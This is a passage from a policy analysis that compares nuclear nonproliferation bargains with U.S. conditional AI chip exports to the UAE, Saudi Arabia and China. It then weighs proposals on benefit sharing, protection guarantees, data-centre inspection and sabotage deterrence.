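|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted ally | 50 | 20 | 0.5 | 80 | 60 | Stops |
| Doubted ally | 80 | 20 | 0.5 | 50 | 45 | Continues |
| Doubted ally, certain punishment | 80 | 20 | 1.0 | 50 | 70 | Continues |
| Doubted ally, foreign suppliers refuse | 80 | 60 | 0.5 | 50 | 85 | Stops |
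| Doubted ally, heavy civil dependence, poor detection | 80 | 20 | 0.3 | 150 | 65 | Continues |
| Doubted ally, heavy civil dependence, good detection | 80 | 20 | 0.9 | 150 | 155 | Stops |

The fourth situation resembles South Korea in 1975, when the French delay added to the effect of American threats. But a government that is denied supplies can find another route, as Pakistan did when it turned to centrifuges.

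The last two situations resemble Taiwan in the 1980s. As long as its military scientists thought they could hide their work, it made sense for Taiwan to promise restraint and continue. Chang's information then made punishment more likely.

The condition also helps explain why Gerzhoy and Lanoszka disagree. A threat to leave increases L if the government believes the ally will stay in return for compliance. If the government concludes that the ally is leaving anyway, the threat reduces g and makes a bomb more attractive. This is why Gerzhoy insists that an assurance accompany the threat. Lanoszka's evidence suggests that allies often doubt such assurances once troops have started to leave.

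In Sweden, Argentina and Brazil, the largest change was in how much the government valued having nuclear weapons. That value fell in Sweden when Prime Minister Erlander changed his mind, and in Argentina and Brazil when their rivalry eased. Neither change required a foreign guarantee.

The condition assumes that a government acts like a single person who knows what a bomb is worth, which is a poor description of Brazil, whose armed forces were divided. It also leaves out what a government might gain by stopping halfway.

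In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe argues that a state can use its nuclear plants to bargain for concessions, but only with the right amount of capability. If it has too little, nobody takes the threat of a bomb seriously, and if it has too much, nobody believes its promise to stop. Matthew Fuhrmann goes further in *Influence without Arms* (2024), arguing that latent capability can itself help to deter enemies. West German leaders sometimes made use of American fears that later West German leaders might want a bomb. Park's government tried something similar with its public hints in 1977, apparently without success.

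Rupal Mehta argues in *Delaying Doomsday* (2020) that states are most likely to end their nuclear weapons programs when others offer them rewards under the threat of military force. The cases here fit the part about rewards but not the part about force. The United States did not threaten to attack South Korea, Taiwan or Sweden, but its threats to end protection or civil nuclear help may have had the same effect on states that depended on it.

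### Ukraine's 1994 assurances

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed, although Moscow kept control of the systems for launching them. On 5 December 1994 Ukraine joined the NPT, and Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to seek action from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. For other disputes they promised only to consult. American negotiators chose the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight, but the title of the Ukrainian text uses the word for guarantees.

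The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia broke its promise when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain had not promised to defend Ukraine, and they responded with weapons, money and sanctions. In the condition above, g had always been small because it depended mostly on the good behaviour of Russia, the state most likely to attack.

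Other governments could conclude from Russia's invasion of Ukraine that a country should not give up nuclear weapons, or the option to build them, in return for a written assurance. They could also conclude that a country in danger needs a defence treaty. Sweden responded to the invasion by joining NATO and did not revive its nuclear program, which suggests that Russia's breach damaged trust in assurances like those Ukraine received in 1994 more than trust in alliances.

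Ukraine cannot have started the current debates in East Asia. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* notes that South Korean conservatives have campaigned for nuclear weapons for more than a decade, mainly because of the North's arsenal. The German debate is more recent. Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?*, describes a German bomb as "on the table" again and expects the outcome to depend on the Russian threat and the American commitment to NATO.

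Recent surveys suggest that no single kind of promise will satisfy every ally. *NATO's Nuclear Types* (Herzog, Rodriguez and Sukin, 2026) surveyed the public in ten NATO countries during the war in Ukraine and found that preferences about the alliance's nuclear policy varied strongly by country. The Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?*, which draws on a 2025 survey of foreign policy experts and officials in 24 allied countries, Israel and Taiwan, found that allies feared entrapment as much as abandonment. An ally that fears entrapment may not welcome the additional troops or nuclear weapons that would reassure its neighbour.

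## Conditional access to AI chips in agreements with Gulf states, allies and China

Companies train and run large AI models on advanced chips, often using tens of thousands of them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of these chips, mainly to keep them from China. The restrictions are a form of supply denial, but they also gave the United States something to trade, as reactor credits did with South Korea in 1975. It now offers chips in return for promises about who will use them and which Chinese suppliers the buyer will drop.

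Conditional access to AI chips is a form of conditional supply, in which a seller provides a controlled good only while the buyer keeps certain promises. Suppose American chips are worth 100 to a buyer, in arbitrary units, and the best substitute is worth 30. The buyer should accept conditions with a burden of up to 70. If Chinese chips improve until they are worth 80, that limit falls to 20. If Washington let Nvidia sell to anyone, the buyer could get the same chips without promising anything. Conditional supply therefore works only while the good can be withheld. A defence treaty or a loan would keep its value even if anyone could buy the chips.

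### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

The best-documented example is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). American officials were suspicious of the company's ties to Chinese firms such as Huawei. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.

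Microsoft announced an investment in G42 four months later. According to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, the investment was worth $1.5 billion and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took a seat on the board. Microsoft said a binding agreement on secure and responsible use of AI, with assurances to both governments, supported the partnership.

It is hard to say how much Chinese equipment G42 removed, because most of the evidence comes from the company and press reports. But G42 made its break with China public almost two years before Washington licensed it to buy large numbers of Nvidia's newest chips. The prospect of American supply, and the risk of losing it, probably changed G42's choice of suppliers. The break did not limit the AI systems that G42 could build.

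### The Abu Dhabi campus and its chips

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a data centre campus there with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42 would build it in partnership with American companies. The White House said that the UAE had promised to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones to keep chips from being diverted to others.

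Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that G42 itself might buy computing power equal to 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, over the life of the deal. That was around four times what the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed. The rule, issued in January 2025, set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

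The plan for the UAE as a whole grew to as many as 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth for G42. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of them. Bloomberg's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reported that some American officials thought Washington had received too little in return, especially on China. Some also thought the May agreement lacked detailed security conditions.

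| Date | What Washington allowed | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A plan for up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | UAE investment in American data centres and protection against diversion |
| Autumn 2025 | Licences for Nvidia chips worth several billion dollars | For American companies' projects in the UAE, but not for G42 |
| November 2025 | Up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for G42 | "Rigorous" security and reporting requirements |
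| July 2026 | Chips without a licence for the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies | G42's and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless Washington extends it |

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced a licence in November 2025 for about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that the plan implied for G42. Deliveries may be lower still, because a licence only sets a maximum. Microsoft was unusually specific about its deliveries that month, when it said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE and had licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip, so the number of newer chips was much smaller. There appears to be no comparable public count for G42.

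The campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, was due to provide 200 megawatts of computing capacity in 2026, or 4 percent of the capacity planned for the whole campus. Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* treated the first licences as settling doubts about the schedule.

### Licence-free chips from July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of countries with easier access to sensitive American goods, including some military equipment (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). UAE government agencies can now import advanced chips without a licence, but state-owned companies do not automatically qualify. The eight approved American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

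G42 and Core42 received the same access to chips, but must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply for fresh approval. The rule does not define the phrase. Washington thus granted access before the companies had met the condition, and kept the deadline as leverage. American courts and regulators could more easily enforce rules against an American company, but this would not by itself prevent misuse of chips in Abu Dhabi.

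The rule's reasons for the new treatment include the UAE's export controls and its work with American officials stationed there, but also its investment in the United States and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the chips as a reward for that help. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, adds that the change created revenue opportunities for American technology companies.

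Supporters argue that closer cooperation makes the chips safer. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security and called some of the criticism inaccurate. Core42 benefits directly from the rule. Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics fear the UAE could rent the computing power to Chinese customers.

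The rule also promised favourable review of licences involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company with ties to the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The investment makes it harder to tell why Washington offered these terms, though this does not show that it influenced the rule.

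Little is public about whether G42 has kept its promises. The company says it will run its licensed chips under a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment. Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* reports that American officials approved the system. ABACC publishes how many inspections it carries out each year and whether it found violations, but there is no comparable public record for G42. Outsiders must rely on the company and on a Commerce Department that has already chosen to give it better treatment.

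### Saudi Arabia

In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, the same limit as for G42. It attached the same broad requirements on security and reporting and said that the approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance". Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, welcomed them as a way to expand the company faster.

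Saudi Arabia's terms diverged from the UAE's in 2026. The July rule gave licence-free access only to approved buyers in the UAE. The Saudi company Humain will need American permission again when it wants more chips, so the United States kept more control over its later purchases, and the Saudi arrangement is closer to ordinary conditional supply.

Both countries have made themselves dependent on a continued supply of American chips. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes their data centre plans as a huge bet on Nvidia. This dependence makes a threat to stop deliveries more serious, much as Taiwan became more vulnerable to a cut in fuel supplies as it built more reactors.

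### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program offers government help to companies rather than a fixed number of chips to a country. Under an executive order from Trump, the Commerce Department chooses groups of companies that can sell a complete package of computing hardware, data tools, AI models, security and applications. The administration has since renamed the program the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program.

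By July 2026 the program had received 78 applications, three times what officials had expected (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). In November the department selected 33 groups led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM. Selection does not guarantee a contract, but the companies get federal help in marketing their packages abroad (IANS, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026) and priority in export reviews (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). From 30 November, companies could also apply with a package built around a specific foreign deal.

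The program's main aim is market share. A foreign government that buys an American package may be less likely to build its AI industry on Chinese technology, and supporters can count that as a security gain. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to use the program as economic statecraft, but warn that it could end up approving deals that companies would make anyway. Federal help for such deals would give Washington little to bargain with.

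### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of governments that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries, including Japan, South Korea and Israel, signed its declaration when the group began in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Another document, on expanding access to AI, had 35 signatories.

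The declaration contains few commitments on chips. Signatories agree only to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology, and that working together to protect sensitive technology is important, according to the text accompanying the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The text sets no number of chips, no penalty for breaking a commitment and no limit on AI development. In August 2026 the State Department added a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

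In November ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer or misuse. The signatories include Singapore, South Korea, Qatar and the UAE, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the declaration provides for five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions.

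Trusted partners that sign either declaration could still lose easy access to chips. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, yet within days the United States imposed a new licence requirement on advanced chips going there, because of the risk that they would reach China.

Critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States. Bean reports these objections in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but defends the group as the best available forum of its kind. A loose declaration is easier for many governments to sign, and working groups may later produce firmer rules. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), accuses the signatories of forming an "exclusive small circle" to blockade the AI supply chain.

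### Chip sales to China

American policy on chip sales to China has changed several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with earlier limits. In July it announced that sales could resume, and Lutnick linked this to a trade deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. In August Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a 25 percent share.

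The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule of 15 January 2026, put the H200 decision into practice. Officials would now judge each licence application for certain chips separately, instead of presuming they would refuse it. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists among the terms a 25 percent tariff and a cap on volume, under which a company could ship to China no more than half as many of a chip as it shipped to American customers.

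The Federal Register notice also requires safeguards against military use and unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory must check each shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. These conditions deal with who uses the chips and whether the use is military, so a civilian Chinese company could still train a more capable model on them.

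The Chinese government was wary of the offer of chips. In 2025 its regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security risks in the H20 chip and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. The companies wanted computing power, but the government also wanted them to support Chinese chipmakers. Offering chips gives the United States leverage over a government only if that government values them, even if the country's companies would gladly pay more for them.

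### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could avoid some restrictions by using chips in other countries. In May 2026 the Commerce Department reminded exporters that companies headquartered in China, and their foreign subsidiaries, needed licences for advanced chips. Quartz (2026) reported that the guidance followed questions about whether Chinese companies had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Chinese companies could also rent chips in a foreign company's data centre.

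The rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this second route. It is meant to stop customers from using foreign data centres to avoid controls on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo.

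"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together if they share work as one system, which makes it harder for an operator to divide a large Chinese contract among several sites.

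Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk restrictions on future exports. The rule also covers chips whose owners later switch them to Chinese customers. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned operations. Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier data centre deals contestable.

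The remote-access rule also addresses part of the criticism of the UAE deal. It restricts chips based on how they are used, and the July rule did not exempt approved Emirati buyers from such restrictions. G42 therefore cannot use its exemption to obtain chips for large-scale rental to Chinese companies. It can still sign contracts below the threshold, and American officials still have to find out who the final customers are.

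### Restraint, revenue and leverage

The arrangements give buyers different benefits, and Washington can withdraw some more easily than others.

| Arrangement | What the recipient gets | What it promises or pays | What Washington can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, including G42 | Advanced chips without a licence | Security measures, investment and, for G42, a break with Chinese suppliers and a change of corporate status | The exemption and future chips |
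| Saudi Arabia's Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent | Security and reporting measures | Later licences |
| American AI Exports Program | Government help for selected companies, which foreign buyers may benefit from | Foreign buyers pay for American packages | Government support and export licences |
| Pax Silica | Cooperation and a loose promise of access | Cooperation on supply chains and protecting technology | Little, because it guarantees little |
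| China | Some chips, one licence at a time | A 25 percent tariff and civilian-use and customer checks | Each new licence |

The published terms do not limit the size of the models a buyer may train, the abilities it may give them or the speed of its work. The UAE gave up some Chinese suppliers and offered investment and military help. Sales to China brought tariff revenue, and the 2025 sales were also part of a bargain over magnets. The United States mostly sought revenue, market share and political concessions, and did not ask for restraint in AI development in return. These deals therefore cannot show that a government would refuse to restrain its AI development if it were offered enough to do so.

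Supporters see market share as a source of future influence. Countries that build their data centres around American chips will keep needing new chips, software and repairs. If Washington refuses to sell, they may buy from Huawei without making any commitments to the United States. Supporters add that sales to China keep its developers using American technology and take revenue from Chinese chipmakers. Critics reply that the chips strengthen a rival, and that generous sales would help close the gap in computing power between the United States and China. Introl, which sells data centre services, cites evidence that export controls have widened that gap.

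AI chips fall behind newer models within a few years, so buyers who want to keep up must return to the seller. This gives the seller more lasting leverage than selling a reprocessing plant, which can separate plutonium for decades after delivery. But chips already installed keep working, and a threat to withhold the next generation becomes less effective as Chinese alternatives improve. Denying chips to China may speed up that improvement by giving Chinese companies more reason to buy domestic ones.

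Washington must also be willing to carry out the threat. In the 1980s it tolerated Pakistan's enrichment work because it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. The UAE's help against Iran and its investment in American companies could make it similarly hard for Washington to cut off G42 in April 2027 if the company has not met its terms.

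## Proposals to replace chip denial with guarantees, shared benefits or inspection

The chip agreements made so far do not limit how capable a buyer's AI may become. Researchers have proposed bargains in which a government would accept safety rules or limits on its AI development in return for shared benefits, protection, or the right to inspect its rivals. Other researchers would rely on the threat of sabotage.

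### Allies, partners and rivals

Washington was able to pressure South Korea and Taiwan into ending their nuclear weapons programs because both depended on it. The main target of chip denial is China, a nuclear-armed rival that has no American protection to lose. Any substitute for chip denial would also have to work for governments whose relations with the United States are very different.

| Target | Closest nuclear case | Likeness | Main difference |
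|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent ally, such as South Korea or Japan | South Korea in 1975 | Relies on American forces and technology | Washington wants its allies to use American AI |
| Partner, such as the UAE | Sweden around 1960 | Attractive American supplies can steer its industry | Sweden promised not to use American fuel for weapons, while chip buyers have accepted no limit on AI development |
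| Rival, China | Argentina and Brazil in the 1970s | Each side fears the other's program and cannot order it to stop | Both sides are nuclear powers, and they have not settled their main disputes |

China has also responded to denial much as Brazil did. Brazil's navy built its own centrifuges after the United States blocked German ones, and China is trying to build its own advanced chips.

The nuclear comparison is also limited because AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, as O'Keefe (2024) acknowledges in *Chips for Peace*. South Korea could cancel its reprocessing plant with no harm to its power industry for years afterward. A country that gave up advanced AI might lose much more, so it would expect a larger reward.

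Software is also easier to steal than plutonium. A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory of models would not reveal the theft. But running a large model takes many chips, which is one reason most proposals concentrate on hardware.

Finally, governments have not agreed on what counts as a dangerous AI system. The IAEA plans its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium, a figure that does not change as engineering improves. For AI, the usual substitute is a limit on the computation used to train a model, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) calls a necessary but imperfect tool. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a model trained at the limit would be as capable as one that had originally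 needed eight times that much computation. A treaty would have to lower its limit repeatedly, and each change could reopen the negotiation.

### Shared benefits in return for safety rules

O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, named his proposal after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civil nuclear technology. Members would regulate their most advanced AI systems to prevent catastrophes. The countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. Members would work together to keep outsiders from undercutting the rules, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

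Under O'Keefe's plan, an international body would set standards that each member would put into its own law. The body's experts and other members would check compliance. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models, so the plan keeps chip denial as the penalty. The bargain resembles the one in the NPT, but the threat to stop supplies is clearer.

The kind of benefit matters because a state could collect it and then leave the agreement. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) distinguishes three kinds of sharing, each with a rough counterpart in the nuclear cases: sharing the resources to develop AI, access to finished systems, and money.

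| Benefit | Example | What the provider can withdraw | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Chips, data, technical training | Future deliveries, but not skills or installed chips | A reprocessing plant |
| Access to AI systems | Cheaper use of a model in the provider's data centres | Access, at any time | Reprocessing a customer's fuel abroad |
| Money | A fund that pays out AI profits | Future payments | Export credits for a reactor |

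Access to a model in someone else's data centre is the easiest benefit to withdraw, so it gives the provider the most leverage. It is also the least attractive to a government that wants independence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a joint project of the United States and its allies, considers both giving members access to centrally hosted models and giving them the trained weights. Members might prefer the weights, but the project could not reliably take them back.

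The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) argues that binding rules on extreme risks will not win broad support unless the same agreement also provides access to AI. It proposes limiting the binding rules to systems above a threshold of computation and capability, and leaving most other AI policy to national governments. It also suggests treating open models, whose weights anyone can download, as public goods. That would help poorer countries, but a provider cannot threaten to withhold a model it has already published.

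A conditional offer also loses value when other suppliers make fewer demands. Clare and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI anyway, and report hundreds of millions of downloads of open models in more than 150 countries. According to the research institute ORF Middle East, Chinese open models are already good enough for most business tasks and cost much less than American ones. The United States had the same problem with South Korea in 1975, when French companies were offering the reactors that Washington was threatening to withhold.

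Another approach is to make governments less interested in building advanced AI themselves. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, recommends that the United States help other countries get useful AI applications, partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". The United States did something similar when it cut the price of enriched uranium, which helped draw Sweden's power industry away from heavy-water reactors. Helping with applications could work for governments that mainly want better hospitals or more productive companies, but not for one that wants military independence.

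Buyers would also have to trust the supplier. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required the AI company Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

Suppose an advanced AI model of its own would be worth 100 to a government, in arbitrary units, and would cost 50 to build. Reliable access to an American model would be worth 70, so a model of its own would add only 30, and the government would not build one. If it saw a 40 percent chance of losing access, that access would be worth only 42. A model of its own would then add 58, and the government would build it.

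In *The Moonshot*, Leicht disputes that countries need their own frontier AI, but finds growing evidence for the fear of American volatility behind that view. A paper from Uppsala University (2026) describes an alternative in which members of a multinational partnership would have guaranteed access to its models and a say in how it trained and controlled them. In 1975 American officials similarly offered South Korea support for a share in a regional reprocessing plant. Joint ownership addresses the fear of losing access better than a supplier's promise does, but the Uppsala paper acknowledges that computing power and energy have been much harder to pool.

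### A promise of protection

A government might also accept limits on its AI if a stronger state promised to protect it from a rival's AI. The protector could warn it of attacks, supply AI systems to defend its networks and threaten to retaliate. A Hoover Institution paper (2024) comes close to this idea. It calls for "coalition intelligence and defense" against AI threats, rather than a purely American effort, but this does not amount to a treaty guarantee.

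The United States is the obvious candidate to make such a promise because it already has alliances and the strongest models. China could offer something similar to its own partners. Defensive tools would be the easiest part to deliver, and Clare and colleagues think sharing them carries fewer risks than sharing some other kinds of AI.

The promise to retaliate would be harder to believe because, unlike with an invasion, a government may not know who carried out a cyberattack or whether AI was involved. According to an OpenAI paper on international security, general technological advances and long-term economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons. If a rival's AI gradually made its economy and armed forces much stronger, the protected state could be in serious danger without any attack that would trigger the guarantee.

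Lanoszka's work on nuclear alliances suggests that allies look for visible commitments, especially troops. An American-run data centre on an ally's territory might offer similar reassurance, since an attack on it would also be an attack on American property and staff. But Washington could switch off the models remotely. If it handed over the weights to rule this out, the ally would no longer need to honour the agreement.

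On the forum LessWrong, eva b argues that middle powers cannot safely ally with a superpower and hope it will respect their sovereignty after AI has given it overwhelming strength. eva b instead proposes a coalition of middle powers that would try to prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. Its members would have to pressure countries they rely on for chips, models and, in many cases, defence. That kind of dependence gave the United States leverage over South Korea and Taiwan.

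An American promise not to use AI against China would resemble Russia's promise to Ukraine in the Budapest Memorandum. China would have little reason to give anything up in return unless it could check what American developers were doing.

### Inspecting data centres

Data centre inspectors could begin by counting chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using a unique identifier for each chip and estimates that governments could have such a system ready within a year. It estimates that joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a site could be ready in less than two years, and cites the monitoring rules of START, an American-Soviet arms control treaty, as earlier work on the method.

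A chip count gives inspectors an upper limit on computation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 of them would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If the operator could account for only 2 × 10²⁵, inspectors would ask about the rest, much as ABACC's inspectors ask about missing uranium. Unlike uranium, which leaves particles that inspectors can collect later, a finished computation may leave no evidence outside the operator's own records.

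Inspectors would therefore also need to know what the chips were doing. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban large-scale training but allow existing AI services to continue. It proposes limiting how quickly chips can exchange data. Thousands of chips training one model normally have to share results constantly, but a small group can answer a user's question by itself. Slow links between groups would therefore obstruct large training runs while allowing chatbots to keep working.

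This distinction is becoming less reliable. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding good answers, and much of that work looks like ordinary use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also points to the growing success of training across many smaller sites, which makes undeclared work harder to find.

| Method | What it could reveal | What is ready or missing |
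|---|---|---|
| Chip identifiers and counts | Missing or extra chips at a declared site | Feasible within a year |
| Joint monitoring of entrances and exits | Chips moving in or out | Feasible within two years |
| Limits on links between chips | Large-scale training, by making it difficult | Weaker against training that needs little communication |
| Monitoring devices in the chips | How an operator used them | Unproven against a government that tries to defeat them |
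| Satellite images, including infrared | Large hidden data centres | Much weaker against small sites |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Depends on someone coming forward |

Operators would want to protect their model weights and customers' data, and governments would not want foreigners inside military data centres. Inspectors in Brazil check enrichment plants without seeing the centrifuges, and data centre inspectors could similarly count chips and test network connections without reading the models. Checking what a computation was for is harder from outside. O'Keefe describes early proposals for chips that could report how someone had used them while keeping most details secret, but he warned in 2024 that nobody knew how well they would resist a well-resourced state. The draft treaty would use different checks at sites sensitive for national security, which protects secrets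 but may leave the most worrying sites with the weakest inspection.

The nuclear cases also show how much inspections depend on finding hidden sites. American scientists visited Dimona for years without finding its underground reprocessing plant, and Chang Hsien-yi, a CIA informant, supplied much of the information that ended Taiwan's program. Whistleblowers could be just as important for AI, because they could expose a secret project even if its developers split the work among small data centres.

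Argentina and Brazil accepted mutual inspection after they had settled their river dispute and shown each other their enrichment plants. The United States and China have done nothing comparable, and either could suspect that the other wanted inspections mainly for espionage. They could still start with a limited exchange, such as each letting the other count the chips at one civilian site. This would test the method and build some confidence, but it would not show how much AI development was happening elsewhere.

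### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a major power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival use AI to gain a permanent advantage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends this idea and argues that the right additional measures could turn an existing impulse towards sabotage into stable deterrence.

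*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate. A state could begin by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a rival's model, and in an extreme case could destroy data centres or the factories that supply their chips. The threat alone might deter governments from the most provocative work. Unlike the other proposals, relying on the threat of sabotage does not require the two sides to like each other or agree on a reward.

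It does require each government to recognise a dangerous project in time. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* objects that AI progress is harder to observe than a nuclear test, and cites US surprise at the cheap and capable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, however, expects China to have time to respond if the move to superintelligence takes months or years, though a sudden breakthrough in methods could still catch China unprepared.

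Even with good intelligence, a government could attack many harmless AI projects by mistake. Suppose it watches 200 foreign projects, of which 10 are dangerous. It correctly identifies 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly suspects 10 percent of the others. If it attacked every project it suspected, it would hit 9 dangerous projects and 19 harmless ones.

Critics also doubt that leaders would have the foresight to act. Defenders of MAIM answer in AI Frontiers that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and that military cyber units already prepare to disrupt it. This is good reason to expect that plans for sabotage would exist, but weaker evidence that a president would order an attack and risk war.

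How far leaders would go may depend on what they think superintelligence could do. IAPS notes that even a very capable AI would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed. If Chinese leaders trusted their nuclear forces to survive, they would have less reason to attack an American data centre. If they doubted this, they might strike early, and the American response could be hard to control.

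The five abandoned nuclear programs offer little support for MAIM, because none of them ended under an American threat of attack. Debs and Monteiro find that enemies can block a weak state's program by threatening to strike it, but China can retaliate. MAIM is closer to Cold War deterrence between nuclear powers than to the methods that ended the South Korean and Taiwanese programs. It could also undermine mutual inspection, since a list of data centres and their contents would help an attacker choose targets.

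### US–China talks in 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they signed nothing and that the chips Washington had licensed for China were still not shipping in September.

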